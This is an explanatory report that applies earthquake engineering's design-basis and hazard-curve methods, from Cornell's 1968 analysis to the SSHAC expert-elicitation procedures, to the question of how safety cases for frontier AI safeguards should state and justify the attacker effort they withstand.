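# Choosing design-basis threats for frontier AI safeguards: what seismic hazard practice implies

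## What a design basis is and why AI safeguards need one

Developers release some of the most capable AI models on the understanding that safeguards work. A safeguard is a measure that stops people from misusing a model, for instance to get help with a biological weapon, or from stealing its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. To assess a developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate, a reader needs to know which attackers the claim covers and how much effort it assumes they will make. A filter that withstands a curious amateur for an afternoon may fail within a month against a funded group.

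Earthquake engineers have faced the same kind of decision for decades. No affordable building can withstand every possible earthquake, so they choose a level of shaking, show that the building can survive it, and accept some chance of stronger shaking. That level is part of the building's design basis, the set of events, at stated severities, that designers must show it can withstand. Security planners use a similar idea, the design-basis threat, which specifies the number, skills, resources and inside help of the attackers that the protection must stop. AI has no agreed method for setting either. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the phrase, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on what it means.

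### Safeguards and safety cases

This report concerns frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the set of frontier models changes as the technology advances. According to the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four companies have said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they have responded with safeguards. The post considers OpenAI's and Anthropic's published evidence that their safeguards are robust to be decent, though short of a full safety case.

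A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The developer usually writes it, someone independent reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for an imaginary model, the objective is to keep the probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷ a year. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. A safety case goes further than a developer's safety framework, which is a company-wide policy that sets, for example, the capability threshold at which stronger protection becomes necessary. The safety case concerns one system and has to explain why following the framework makes that system safe enough.

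Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following a list of design rules was enough. Critics say that safety cases can create false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do.

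A safety case that relies on safeguards needs to include an assumed attacker. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, preferably with the threat actors and assumptions they have in mind. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for a hypothetical developer. Its attacker is a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A red team, meaning people paid to get past the safeguards, then measures how much effort that takes. This is close to a design-basis threat, but it sets no upper limit on the attacker's time, so the developer has to estimate separately how long the most persistent novice would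 keep trying.

### Hazard, risk and the edge of the design basis

In nuclear safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, by established criteria, so that a facility can withstand them without exceeding authorized limits. Anything more severe is beyond design basis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* applies the term to possible accident sequences that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. The boundary of a design basis therefore depends on a judgement about likelihood, which can be wrong.

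Regulators also consider events more severe than the design basis. The IAEA's *SSR 2/1 (Rev. 1)* (2024), a set of training slides on its standard for reactor design, calls for enough margin to avoid cliff-edge effects, in which a slightly more severe event causes far more damage. For equipment that is the last barrier to a large release of radiation, the margin has to cover hazards worse than the design basis. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the response when prevention fails. If so, AI policy offers less guidance on events beyond the design basis.

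In seismology, hazard is how likely a place is to shake at a given strength, and risk is how likely the shaking is to hurt someone or destroy something. The US Geological Survey's *Introduction to the National Seismic Hazard Maps* gives the example of two California faults, one under a populated region and one in remote country, which may pose the same hazard but very different risks. Risk also depends on building quality. Safety engineering uses "hazard" differently, to mean any circumstance that could lead to harm, with no rate attached.

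A hazard curve is a graph of how often per year the shaking at a site exceeds each level. The USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?* explains how to build one. Take every earthquake that could plausibly affect the site. For each, multiply its yearly rate by the probability that it would shake the site harder than some level a. Add up the products:

λ(a) = Σ (rate of earthquake i) × P(shaking > a, given earthquake i)

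Repeating this for other values of a and joining the points gives a curve that falls from left to right, because stronger shaking is rarer.

### What a return period means

The return period T of a level of shaking is the reciprocal of its yearly rate, T = 1/λ(a). Building codes often state the same thing as a chance over 50 years, and the conversion takes one assumption: that exceedances arrive independently at a constant average rate, which makes them a Poisson process. In t years one then expects t/T of them. The probability of seeing none is exp(−t/T), so the probability of at least one is

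P = 1 − exp(−t/T)

A 10 percent probability of exceedance (P) over 50 years (t) gives a return period (T) of −50/ln(0.90), or 475 years. A 2 percent probability over 50 years gives a return period of −50/ln(0.98), or 2,475 years.

The shaking level of a "475-year earthquake" has a 63 percent chance of being exceeded at least once in 475 years. The chance that it is never exceeded in that time is 37 percent, and the chance that it is exceeded two or more times is 26 percent, so the term does not mean, as people often think, an earthquake that comes every 475 years. Under the Poisson assumption, the odds for next year are the same even if the shaking came last year. A 10 percent chance in 50 years becomes about 65 percent over 500 years. The USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* discusses the mistake of multiplying the 10 percent by ten and concluding that the event is certain within 500 years.

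Return periods also sound more reassuring than they are when there are many sites. If a hundred towns are far enough apart to shake independently, and each is built for its own 475-year motion, shaking should exceed the design level at one of them about every five years.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to catastrophe from misaligned AI. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Finding a defensible rate to put into the formula is the hard part.

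### Why surviving the design event does not settle the risk

Even if a building is certain to survive its 475-year shaking, its chance of collapse is still unknown, because stronger shaking is possible and we may learn little from the design calculation about how the building would behave then. Estimating that chance also requires a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a structure fails at each level of severity. The yearly rate of failure is the yearly frequency of each severity multiplied by the probability of failure at that severity, summed over all severities.

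*The Use of Return Periods as a Basis for Design* (Considine and Glynn, 2004) works through a calculation of this kind for an occupied building at a chemical plant. British industry guidance told designers to make such buildings resist the explosion with a 10,000-year return period and to ignore anything rarer, aiming to keep each occupant's risk of death near one in a million a year. This works well in a hypothetical example from the British safety regulator, where the design blast is 430 millibars and the largest possible blast is 500, so a building that survives the design blast probably survives them all. At a real project, the 10,000-year blast was only 150 millibars, while the largest possible one was again 500. Someone always in that building would face a risk of death of about 89 in a million a year, of which 77 in a million would come from blasts stronger than the design blast.

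Their earthquake example compares tanks of liquefied natural gas in New York and San Francisco. The American standard of the time required the New York tank to contain its gas through shaking with a return period of 4,000 years, and the San Francisco tank through shaking with a return period of 5,000 years. These return periods are similar, but the New York tank is more likely to fail, even though New York has fewer earthquakes. Shaking with a return period of 50,000 years is 3.5 times the design level in New York and 1.5 times the design level in San Francisco. The chance of failure depends on how quickly the hazard curve falls off beyond the design level, and New York's falls off more slowly when shaking is measured as a multiple of that level.

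Safeguards raise the same problem. In a hypothetical example, developers A and B each show that their safeguards hold against 100 hours of skilled effort, and each faces one attempt a year that goes beyond 100 hours. A's attackers give up at 120 hours, and the safeguards fail against one in ten of them. B's attackers carry on to 1,000 hours, and the safeguards fail against nine in ten. Over ten years A should expect one failure and B nine, although both made the same true claim. A safety case needs to state a threat level, meaning the severity of attack it claims its safeguards withstand, because otherwise nobody can check the claim. It also needs some account of the attackers who go beyond that level.

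### From shaking to attack effort

The A and B example already relies on a set of correspondences between the two fields. Set out in full, with the nearest thing to a measurement that exists on the AI side, they look like this:

| Earthquake engineering | AI safeguards | Nearest AI measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking at a site | Attack effort: time, skill, money | Hours of red-team work |
| Hazard curve | Attempts per year that exceed each level of effort | Distribution of the time a novice would spend, in Clymer and colleagues |
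| Design level of shaking | Threat level in the safety case | A stated attacker, such as the novice |
| Structure | Safeguards around the model | Refusal training, classifiers, account bans |
| Fragility curve | Probability that safeguards fail at a given effort | Harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent |
| Collapse | Large-scale harm | Expert estimates of an attacker's success |

Some rows fit better than others. An attacker who gets past a safeguard still has to carry out the attack, so a single successful jailbreak (an input that makes a model answer what it should refuse) resembles a cracked column more than a fallen building. Effort is also hard to measure on one scale, as is shaking. The USGS notes that peak ground acceleration is a good index of the demand on buildings up to about seven storeys, but taller ones need other measures. Red-team hours may likewise be a fair index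 for jailbreaks but a poor one for theft of the weights, where an insider's help could matter more than time.

Three doubts are more serious: attackers adapt, AI capability grows, and the record is short. An attacker may look for the weakest target, so the rate of attack can depend on the safeguard itself, whereas the rate of earthquakes does not depend on how strong the buildings are.

Growing capability undermines the assumption of a constant rate behind 1 − exp(−t/T). If an attack severity has a yearly rate of 1 in 475, and that rate doubles every year (again an invented figure) as models become more useful to attackers, the chance of at least one exceedance over ten years is about 88 percent, compared with 2 percent at a constant rate. A return period in centuries means little under those conditions, and a rate for the next few months would be easier to defend. Buhl and colleagues allow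 for growth in their sketch by including a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, plus some further training. Unlike a building's design basis, their safety case expires once the model has used up the buffer, and a new one is then required.

Seismologists also have a short record to work from. The Financial Protection Forum's *Earthquake Risk Modeling* (2025) puts recurrence intervals at a given place between several decades and several thousand years, so recent experience is a poor guide. But seismologists can also count small earthquakes and dig for traces of prehistoric ones, while AI misuse is too new to have an older record to study. For biological risk, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack as a key missing input. When data are thin, estimates are uncertain, and a different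 estimate can change the design level a lot. In the chemical plant study, Considine and Glynn found that doubling the estimated frequency of explosions tripled the blast that the building had to resist.

Jackson and colleagues argue that, apart from any problem with data, nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, while nobody can do that for general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment. This seems right about AI risk as a whole. The objection is weaker against a narrower claim, such as one about novices who pursue a single route to harm through a company's own interface. A design basis is a way of making claims that narrow, but everything outside the claim then needs separate treatment.

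Direct comparisons between seismic practice and AI safeguards are rare. Writers on AI have mostly borrowed from other fields. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain, and MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) starts from oil refining and chemicals. The closest link is *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which proposes using design-basis events and threats to replace illustrative scenarios with justified worst cases that bound the possibilities. It separates resilience within the design basis from the harder problem of resilience beyond it. However, it mentions earthquakes only as one example of a design-basis event, and it warns that listing a set of events with adequate coverage may be difficult for AI. Hatz's review offers some reason to compare unlike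 fields, because many of the works used the nuclear case for its vocabulary or as a caution about what would fail, and neither use required the two technologies to be much alike.

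## 1968 to 1978: the hazard curve and the choice of a return period

Until the late 1960s, American engineers mostly chose a level of shaking without a hazard curve. For ordinary buildings, they used a zone map. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey issued a national one in 1948 and called it a "probability" map, but according to Scawthorn's *History of Seismic Risk Analysis* (2008), it only grouped places by the strongest shaking observed there. The Survey moved Charleston, South Carolina, to a lower zone in 1949 and withdrew the map in 1950, but the Uniform Building Code used it until 1970. For a large project, engineers could ask a seismologist, who might give a single figure such as the "maximum credible" intensity at the site.

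### The trouble with a maximum credible earthquake

Cornell (1968), in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, objected that such figures were ill defined. An engineer given a "maximum credible" intensity cannot tell whether stronger shaking is impossible or merely rare. Cornell thought that even a well-defined figure, such as the 50-year intensity, was not enough, because it does not show how quickly the risk falls as the intensity rises, which someone deciding whether to pay for a stronger building needs to know.

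He also thought that seismologists who gave a single figure were making decisions that belonged to someone else. They would probably give a more conservative figure for a dam than for a warehouse, even if the ground beneath the two was the same. They would then be weighing cost against safety without knowing what the extra strength would cost or how the structure would perform.

It is hard to identify a worst case even for a simple site. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA)* (Baker, 2008) gives the example of a site 10 km from a fault capable of a magnitude 6.5 earthquake and 30 km from another capable of magnitude 7.5. The nearer earthquake is worse for short, stiff buildings, and the larger one is worse for tall, flexible ones. Shaking also varies widely within one earthquake. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments 1 to 3 km from the rupture recorded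 anything from 0.15 g to more than 1 g on the same measure, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Someone can always propose a stronger motion that is still plausible. Engineers still use the abbreviation MCE, but it now stands for "maximum considered" rather than "maximum credible" earthquake, which at least makes clear that people chose the limit.

### Cornell's method, step by step

Others had combined earthquake rates with distances before Cornell. Kawasumi published a probabilistic map of Japan in 1951, and Housner described a similar approach in a little-used 1952 report for the US Navy. Scawthorn credits Cornell with a clear method that others could reproduce. This method is now called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. Its simplest case is a site near one straight fault.

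*Sources and activity.* Earthquakes large enough to matter to engineers, those above some minimum magnitude m₀, occur along the fault at an average rate of ν a year. Each is equally likely to start anywhere along it.

*Magnitudes.* Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular way. The Gutenberg–Richter law puts the number n of earthquakes above magnitude m at log₁₀ n = a − bm, where a and b are constants for the region. If b is 1, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. Given that an earthquake exceeds m₀, the probability that it also exceeds m is

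P(M > m) = exp[−β(m − m₀)], with β = b ln 10

*Attenuation.* Shaking weakens with distance. Cornell used Modified Mercalli intensity, a scale from 1 to 12 that grades the effects of shaking at a particular place, and took the intensity I at distance R from an earthquake of magnitude M to be

I = c₁ + c₂M − c₃ ln R

where seismologists estimate the three constants from past earthquakes. To cause an intensity above i from a distance r, an earthquake therefore needs a magnitude of at least (i + c₃ ln r − c₁)/c₂. Putting that into the magnitude law gives

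P(I > i, from distance r) = exp[β(m₀ + c₁/c₂)] × r^(−βc₃/c₂) × exp(−βi/c₂)

Only the middle factor depends on distance. K is the first factor times the average of the middle factor over all the places on the fault where the earthquake might start. The chance that the next earthquake exceeds intensity i at the site is K exp(−βi/c₂), as long as i is not too small.

*Arrivals.* Suppose that earthquakes arrive as a Poisson process with rate ν, and that each independently has a probability p of exceeding i at the site. The exceedances then form a Poisson process too, with rate νp. This gives the hazard curve and, since T = 1/λ, the intensity for any return period:

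λ(i) = νK exp(−βi/c₂)

i = (c₂/β) ln(νKT)

With several faults, one calculates λ for each and adds the results. Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Seismic Risk Analysis* (2018) reproduces what she calls her late husband's "cocktail-napkin" version of this calculation, which sums along each fault and then over all the faults. She says the basic framework is still the same.

### A site in Turkey

Cornell applied this to a site 40 km from a major fault system in Turkey. A line fitted to 1,953 years of records implied about one earthquake a decade above magnitude 5, and he assumed that all of them happened along 650 km of fault. For attenuation he borrowed constants from California. The result was

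i = 0.98 ln(6.9T)

The table below lists values from this formula. The last column, calculated from Cornell's attenuation equation, gives the magnitude an earthquake would need to cause that intensity from the nearest point on the fault, about 45 km from the site.

| Return period (years) | Chance of exceedance in 50 years | Intensity | Magnitude needed at the nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 6.4 | 5.2 |
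| 475 | 10% | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| 2,475 | 2% | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 15.4 | 11.5 |

Doubling the return period T, which halves the risk of exceeding the design level, always raises the design intensity by 0.98 × ln 2, or about 0.7 units. An engineer can't work out from a "maximum credible" figure alone how much the design level must rise to reduce the risk by a given amount.

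The bottom row is absurd because the intensity scale stops at 12, which the formula reaches at about 30,000 years, and nobody has recorded an earthquake much above magnitude 9.5. The magnitude law has no upper limit, so the intensity keeps rising as T grows. Cornell acknowledged this. He wrote that magnitudes may be bounded and that a bound might matter at long return periods, but that the data on large earthquakes were too thin to support any particular assumption.

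Suppose that this fault could not produce an earthquake above magnitude 8 (an invented limit). Recalculating with that cap lowers the 475-year intensity by about 0.3 and the 10,000-year intensity by more than 1. The analysis therefore depends on a largest possible earthquake again, this time as an input. I think this is still an improvement, since anyone who disagrees with the input can change it and see how the answer changes.

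Cornell's second example shows how much a hazard estimate can depend on an input with no direct data. A hypothetical site has two faults nearby and scattered earthquakes in the surrounding plain. The closer fault had no recorded earthquakes, but it resembled the other geologically, so Cornell gave it the same activity per kilometre. Leaving it out for lack of a record would have meant assuming its earthquake rate was zero. In his results, the closer fault accounts for about 40 percent of the rate at which strong accelerations occur at the site.

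The Poisson assumption was another simplification. It ignores aftershocks and conflicts with the theory that strain builds up on a fault between large earthquakes. Cornell defended it as adequate for the rare, large events that matter to engineers. He also pointed out that if the rate changes over time, one can replace νt with the sum of the rate over the period. The mathematics therefore still works if attackers become more numerous as AI models improve, provided that somebody can forecast the increase.

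His formula also gave a single intensity for each combination of magnitude and distance, with no allowance for scatter like that at Chi-Chi. Later analysts added the scatter, which raises the calculated frequency of strong shaking at a site. The method as a whole also has critics. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2016) object that nobody has validated it by objective testing.

### How 10 percent in 50 years became the standard

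A hazard curve does not determine which point on it to choose. The choice that became standard in the United States, the motion with a 10 percent chance of exceedance in 50 years, first appeared on a national map in Algermissen and Perkins (1976). *A Probabilistic Estimate of Maximum Acceleration in Rock* applied Cornell's method to the 48 contiguous states for the US Geological Survey and mapped the acceleration at that probability. Algermissen and Perkins divided the country into 71 source zones, estimated a rate for each, mostly from historical earthquakes, and replaced Cornell's integrals with sums that a computer could evaluate on a grid. They calculated the equivalent return period as 475 years, but preferred the longer wording because people tended to think that a 475-year motion could not occur within 475 years.

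They justified that level in one sentence, writing that 10 percent in 50 years "seems reasonable" for structures that should stay operable after a large earthquake and was generally more conservative than practice at the time. They gave no calculation of deaths or costs, and they said the map was more useful for comparing regions than for its absolute values.

They examined more thoroughly which inputs mattered. Outside California, the mapped acceleration roughly doubled when the return period increased fivefold, so doubling the rate of earthquakes in a zone raised the acceleration by only about a third. In a test on Kansas and Oklahoma, doubling the rates barely moved the contours, but raising the maximum magnitudes by 1.2 units changed the map dramatically. Yet they knew least about the maximum magnitude, and in many cases they saw no satisfactory way to set it "other than personal preference".

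The mapped accelerations are insensitive to earthquake rates partly because the map holds the probability of exceedance fixed and lets the acceleration vary. If an engineer has fixed the acceleration instead, doubling the rate of earthquakes doubles the rate of exceedance. An AI developer that has fixed its threat level is in the engineer's position, so an error in the estimated number of attackers produces a proportional error in the estimated rate of attacks that exceed that level.

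Two years later, in 1978, the Applied Technology Council published *Tentative Provisions for the Development of Seismic Regulations for Buildings*, which engineers call ATC 3-06. The 85 or so specialists who wrote it wanted the probability of exceeding the design shaking to be roughly the same across the country, though they admitted that not everyone in the profession supported this policy. They rejected designing for the maximum credible motion because it would cost too much and because experts could not agree on what that motion was, especially in places with few earthquakes.

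According to the 1978 report's commentary, the committee first settled on a suitable level of design motion for the more seismic parts of California, for various reasons. It then noticed that contours drawn from this level agreed reasonably well with those of Algermissen and Perkins at the California border, and used their map as a guide for the rest of the country. STRUCTURE magazine (2016) describes the report as declaring that design motions had a 475-year return period. The commentary, however, says that the 90 percent chance of no exceedance in 50 years was not the original criterion. It calls the 50-year interval "a rather arbitrary convenience" which did not imply that buildings last 50 years.

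In the most active parts of California, the committee capped the design value at 0.4 g, where the 1976 map had contours of 0.6 g. Part of the gap arose because the committee switched to an "effective" acceleration, which is usually lower than the peak. But it also doubted that requiring more than 0.4 g would lead to stronger buildings, and it described the cap as partly a product of "judgment and compromise". After smoothing and adjustment, the committee estimated an 80 to 90 percent chance that the design values would not be exceeded in 50 years. An 80 percent chance corresponds to a return period of 224 years.

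So the 475-year level was largely a convention, and its two sources disagreed on its purpose. Algermissen and Perkins had recommended it for structures that must keep working, while the Applied Technology Council used it to protect lives in ordinary buildings. It was still a practical choice, because engineers across the country could apply it and its expected average cost was less than 1 percent of a building's price. The Building Seismic Safety Council's *NEHRP Recommended Provisions for the Development of Seismic Regulations for New Buildings* (1985) built on the 1978 document, and American codes kept the level until they moved to 2,475 years and later to a target for the risk of collapse.

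The committee later estimated the risk it had accepted by combining the hazard curve with a rough fragility curve. It found about a 1 percent chance that a given building would suffer life-threatening damage in 50 years. The chance of at least one case was 10 percent for a city with 100 such buildings and 35 percent for five such cities. The committee remarked that a building's owner, a city official and a state official would therefore see the same rules as offering different levels of safety.

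### A stricter level for nuclear plants

Algermissen and Perkins thought a 10 percent chance of exceedance in 50 years was too high for some structures. They suggested nuclear power plants might need a design motion with no more than a 0.5 percent chance of exceedance in 50 years, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. The Applied Technology Council left nuclear plants out of its provisions because such plants needed special consideration.

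A plant and an office block on the same site have the same hazard curve, but designers set a stricter target for the plant because its failure could harm far more people. At Cornell's Turkish site, lengthening the return period from 475 to 10,000 years raises the intensity from 7.9 to 10.9. By the rule of thumb for places outside California, the same change multiplies the acceleration by about 3.7.

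A longer return period also takes designers to a part of the hazard curve where they know less. Algermissen and Perkins guessed that the last century of earthquakes would be a correct guide to the next one 90 to 95 percent of the time. They did not think the historical record alone was enough to determine how often earthquakes recur over 1,000 to 10,000 years. Worse consequences justify a rarer design event, but the estimate of that event then depends more on assumptions such as the maximum magnitude. An AI developer that wanted protection against the rarest and most determined attackers would face the same problem, because it would have the least data about them.

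### Who estimates and who decides

I think the most useful part of Cornell's paper for AI is its division of labour. Seismologists estimate how often each level of shaking occurs, and engineers, who know what strength costs and what failure would mean, choose the level to design for. The Applied Technology Council went further and said that acceptable seismic risk is a matter of public policy for "a specific government body" to determine.

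A safety case for an AI model involves the same two jobs: estimating how many people a year will attempt misuse at each level of skill and effort, and deciding which of those attempts the safeguards must withstand. If a developer announces that its safeguards stop all credible attackers, a reader cannot tell whether it left out stronger attackers because they are rare or because stopping them would be expensive. Evidence could refute the claim that they are rare, but leaving them out because of the expense is a decision that somebody should be answerable for.

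An AI developer usually writes its own safety case, so it also estimates the attacks its safeguards will face. If its board, rather than a regulator, decides which level of attack to design for, the same company makes both judgments while paying for the safeguards and profiting from the release. Cornell worried that seismologists would shade their figures upward for important projects, but a company in this position has a reason to shade its figures downward.

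Fully separating the estimate from the decision may be impractical. The developer holds the usage records and knows its safeguards best, so outsiders would struggle to make the estimate without its help. Attackers also respond to safeguards, so the estimate depends partly on the decision. The estimators could therefore produce a separate curve for each set of safeguards under consideration, before anyone chooses between them. They could also report Cornell's exchange rate, meaning how much more attack effort the safeguards would have to withstand to halve the yearly rate of attempts that exceed the threat level.

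The 0.4 g cap shows that even people who understand the difference between the two jobs can mix them. The committee allowed its doubts about what a building code could achieve to influence a map of ground motion. But it wrote down its reasons, so a later reader can see which were scientific. An AI developer could easily record its reasons in the same way.

An outside body could take over the decision more easily than the estimate, because the decision requires less inside knowledge. Moving it outside the company also makes sense because each developer sees mainly the risk from its own models, much as an owner sees a 1 percent risk to one building, while a government has to consider all the developers at once.

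## 1980s and 1990s: hazard estimates when experts disagree

Cornell's method requires an earthquake rate, a maximum magnitude and an attenuation equation. Seismologists had records of too few large earthquakes east of the Rocky Mountains to agree on these inputs. One of those earthquakes struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the NRC to assess how likely similar earthquakes were along the eastern seaboard, where nuclear plants already stood.

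The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to calculate hazard curves for all 69 plant sites in the region. A consortium of utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, for a separate study of 56 of them. According to Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994), Livermore questioned 11 experts on where and how often earthquakes occur and five on how strongly the ground shakes, while EPRI divided its earthquake experts into six teams.

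### Two answers for the same sites

Each group combined its experts' inputs in many ways, which gave a family of hazard curves for each site. Analysts summarise each family by its median, which has half the weight on either side, or by its mean, the weighted average of the yearly rates. The two studies' medians were generally within a factor of two at a peak acceleration of 0.2 g, and *Imperfect science* (1997) describes them as in general agreement. The means differed by orders of magnitude, according to a review by the National Research Council, and Livermore's were consistently higher. Both studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but they differed on whether earthquakes were a serious threat to the plants.

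Livermore's researchers first traced the gap to three choices. The groups had counted earthquakes from different minimum magnitudes, they had used different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil. This did not explain why competent people with much the same data had chosen such different inputs.

A later study at Livermore pointed to the laboratory's questionnaires, which had asked experts for the two constants in the Gutenberg–Richter law, log₁₀ n = a − bm, with a range for each. But the line has to match the record of small earthquakes, so a lower b requires a lower a. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 1, and an analyst tries b = 0.9. To keep the line matched to the record at magnitude 4, the analyst must lower a to 2.6, and the calculated rate of earthquakes above magnitude 7 doubles. If the analyst ignores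 the link and pairs b = 0.9 with a high value of a, say 3.5, that rate rises about sixteenfold.

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore interviewed the experts in person. It showed them curves drawn from their old answers alongside the earthquake record, and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected above each of two magnitudes. Their preferred values hardly changed, but their ranges narrowed considerably. The new answers, together with new interviews on ground motion, cut the mean hazard at 0.2 g by a factor of 5 to 30. The answers about earthquake rates accounted for a factor of about five, so much of the original estimate came from the questionnaire's design. The National Research Council considered the remaining gap satisfactory, given the uncertainties.

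By then the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI had set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members included Cornell. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) set out its conclusions. The committee doubted that anyone had completely explained the gap, but attributed such differences mainly to procedure and only secondarily to seismology.

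### Logic trees, means and medians

The committee distinguished aleatory uncertainty, the variation from one event to the next that would remain even with a correct model, from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model or parameter is correct. With thousands of years of records from a site, seismologists could almost eliminate the epistemic uncertainty, but they still could not say how strongly the site would shake next year.

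Budnitz and colleagues give the example of an analyst who sees a 40 percent chance that an event's annual rate is 1 in 100 and a 60 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. Over ten years, the chance of at least one event is 9.5 percent at the higher rate and 1 percent at the lower. The 9.5 and 1 percent express aleatory uncertainty, while the 40 and 60 percent express epistemic uncertainty. The weighted average of the two ten-year chances is 4.4 percent.

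The line between randomness and lack of knowledge is partly a convention, since a better model may explain what had looked random. But experts who don't define the line clearly may answer different questions. In a study of the Peach Bottom reactor, a panel gave probabilities for the pressure at which the containment building would fail. The members then found that they had interpreted the task differently. They debated whether there was one true failure pressure, which they did not know, or whether the failure pressure varied.

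Analysts use a logic tree to account for epistemic uncertainty in a hazard curve. At each branching point, they list alternative models and assign them weights that add up to 1. Each path through the tree gives a hazard curve, weighted by the product of the weights along that path. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, credit Kulkarni and colleagues with pioneering this approach in 1984.

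In a small tree with invented numbers, the maximum magnitude is either 6 (weight 0.7) or 7 (weight 0.3), and shaking fades with distance either quickly (weight 0.8) or slowly (weight 0.2).

| Path | Weight | Exceedances of 0.1 g per million years | Exceedances of 0.5 g per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 6, quick fading | 0.56 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Magnitude 6, slow fading | 0.14 | 1,500 | 10 |
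| Magnitude 7, quick fading | 0.24 | 1,200 | 20 |
| Magnitude 7, slow fading | 0.06 | 2,000 | 400 |
| **Median** | | 1,000 | 4 |
| **Mean** | | 1,178 | 32 |

The mean is 18 percent above the median at 0.1 g and eight times the median at 0.5 g. The last path has 6 percent of the weight but supplies 74 percent of the mean at 0.5 g. Models that fit the same records tend to give similar estimates for common shaking but widely different ones for rare shaking. When estimates span several powers of ten, their average depends mostly on the largest.

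In real studies, the mean hazard estimate also rises further above the median as shaking gets stronger. In Livermore's revised figures for the Arkansas plant, the mean exceedance rate is 2.4 times the median at an acceleration of 50 cm/s², 4.4 times at 250 and about 10 times at 1,000, which is roughly 1 g. The gap is smaller for the shaking expected at a fixed return period, because hazard curves are steep. In an example from Hadjian (2004, in *Earthquake Reliability of Structures*), the mean acceleration is 2 percent above the median at a return period of 100 years and about 25 percent above it at 10,000. An AI developer that has fixed its threat level and wants to know how often attacks will exceed it faces the larger gap, between mean and median rates.

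Formal decision theory favours the mean because the mean counts every model in proportion to its weight. But even a small weight on an extreme model can change the mean substantially. Halving the weight on slow fading in the small tree lowers the mean at 0.5 g by 36 percent and leaves the median unchanged. A US Department of Energy standard, DOE (1992), described medians as stable estimators of hazard at a site. However, the median can also fail to reflect a much more extreme result. In the tree, it would still be 4 if the last path gave 40,000 exceedances instead of 400. Budnitz and colleagues thought that when epistemic uncertainty is very large, decision-makers need to see the full spread as well as the average.

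### The SSHAC procedure

The committee asked hazard analysts to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the informed technical community would hold if it did the study itself. This meant capturing the community's best estimates, the spread of opinion around them, and the extremes that someone could still defend. The committee did not expect experts to agree on one correct model.

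To do this, the committee separated roles that earlier studies had mixed up. A proponent argues for one hypothesis. An evaluator weighs all the hypotheses, including any of their own. An integrator combines the evaluations into one distribution and takes responsibility for it. The same person may change roles during a study, but everyone has to know which role that person is filling at the time. The committee insisted on a responsible integrator partly because some experts in the Livermore and EPRI studies had felt disconnected from the final results.

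The guidelines define four levels of study:

| Level | What the integrator does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews the literature and weights the models |
| 2 | Also contacts proponents and people with special data |
| 3 | Brings them together to debate |
| 4 | Leads a panel of evaluators and combines their judgments |

A sponsor can choose a different level for each question. In the committee's example of a bridge in Illinois, a dispute over large prehistoric earthquakes gets a Level 3 study, and everything else gets Level 1.

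The committee tested the panel method in workshops on ground motion. Experts disagreed about which single model they would choose, but they assigned very similar weights when they spread them across all the models. An integrator can therefore often report a shared view of the disagreement even when the experts have not resolved it.

Combining the panel's answers is harder when one member will accept only a single model. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts used a model that combined Californian and eastern data, and a consultancy that reviewed the study recommended deleting that model. Under equal weights, a position held by one member of a five-person panel gets 20 percent. If four more evaluators joined and none agreed with that member, the position would get one-ninth, or 11 percent. Budnitz and colleagues therefore let the integrator reduce the weight of an outlier who does not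 represent a fifth of the wider community. This limits one expert's effect on the mean, but the result then depends on the community being broadly right.

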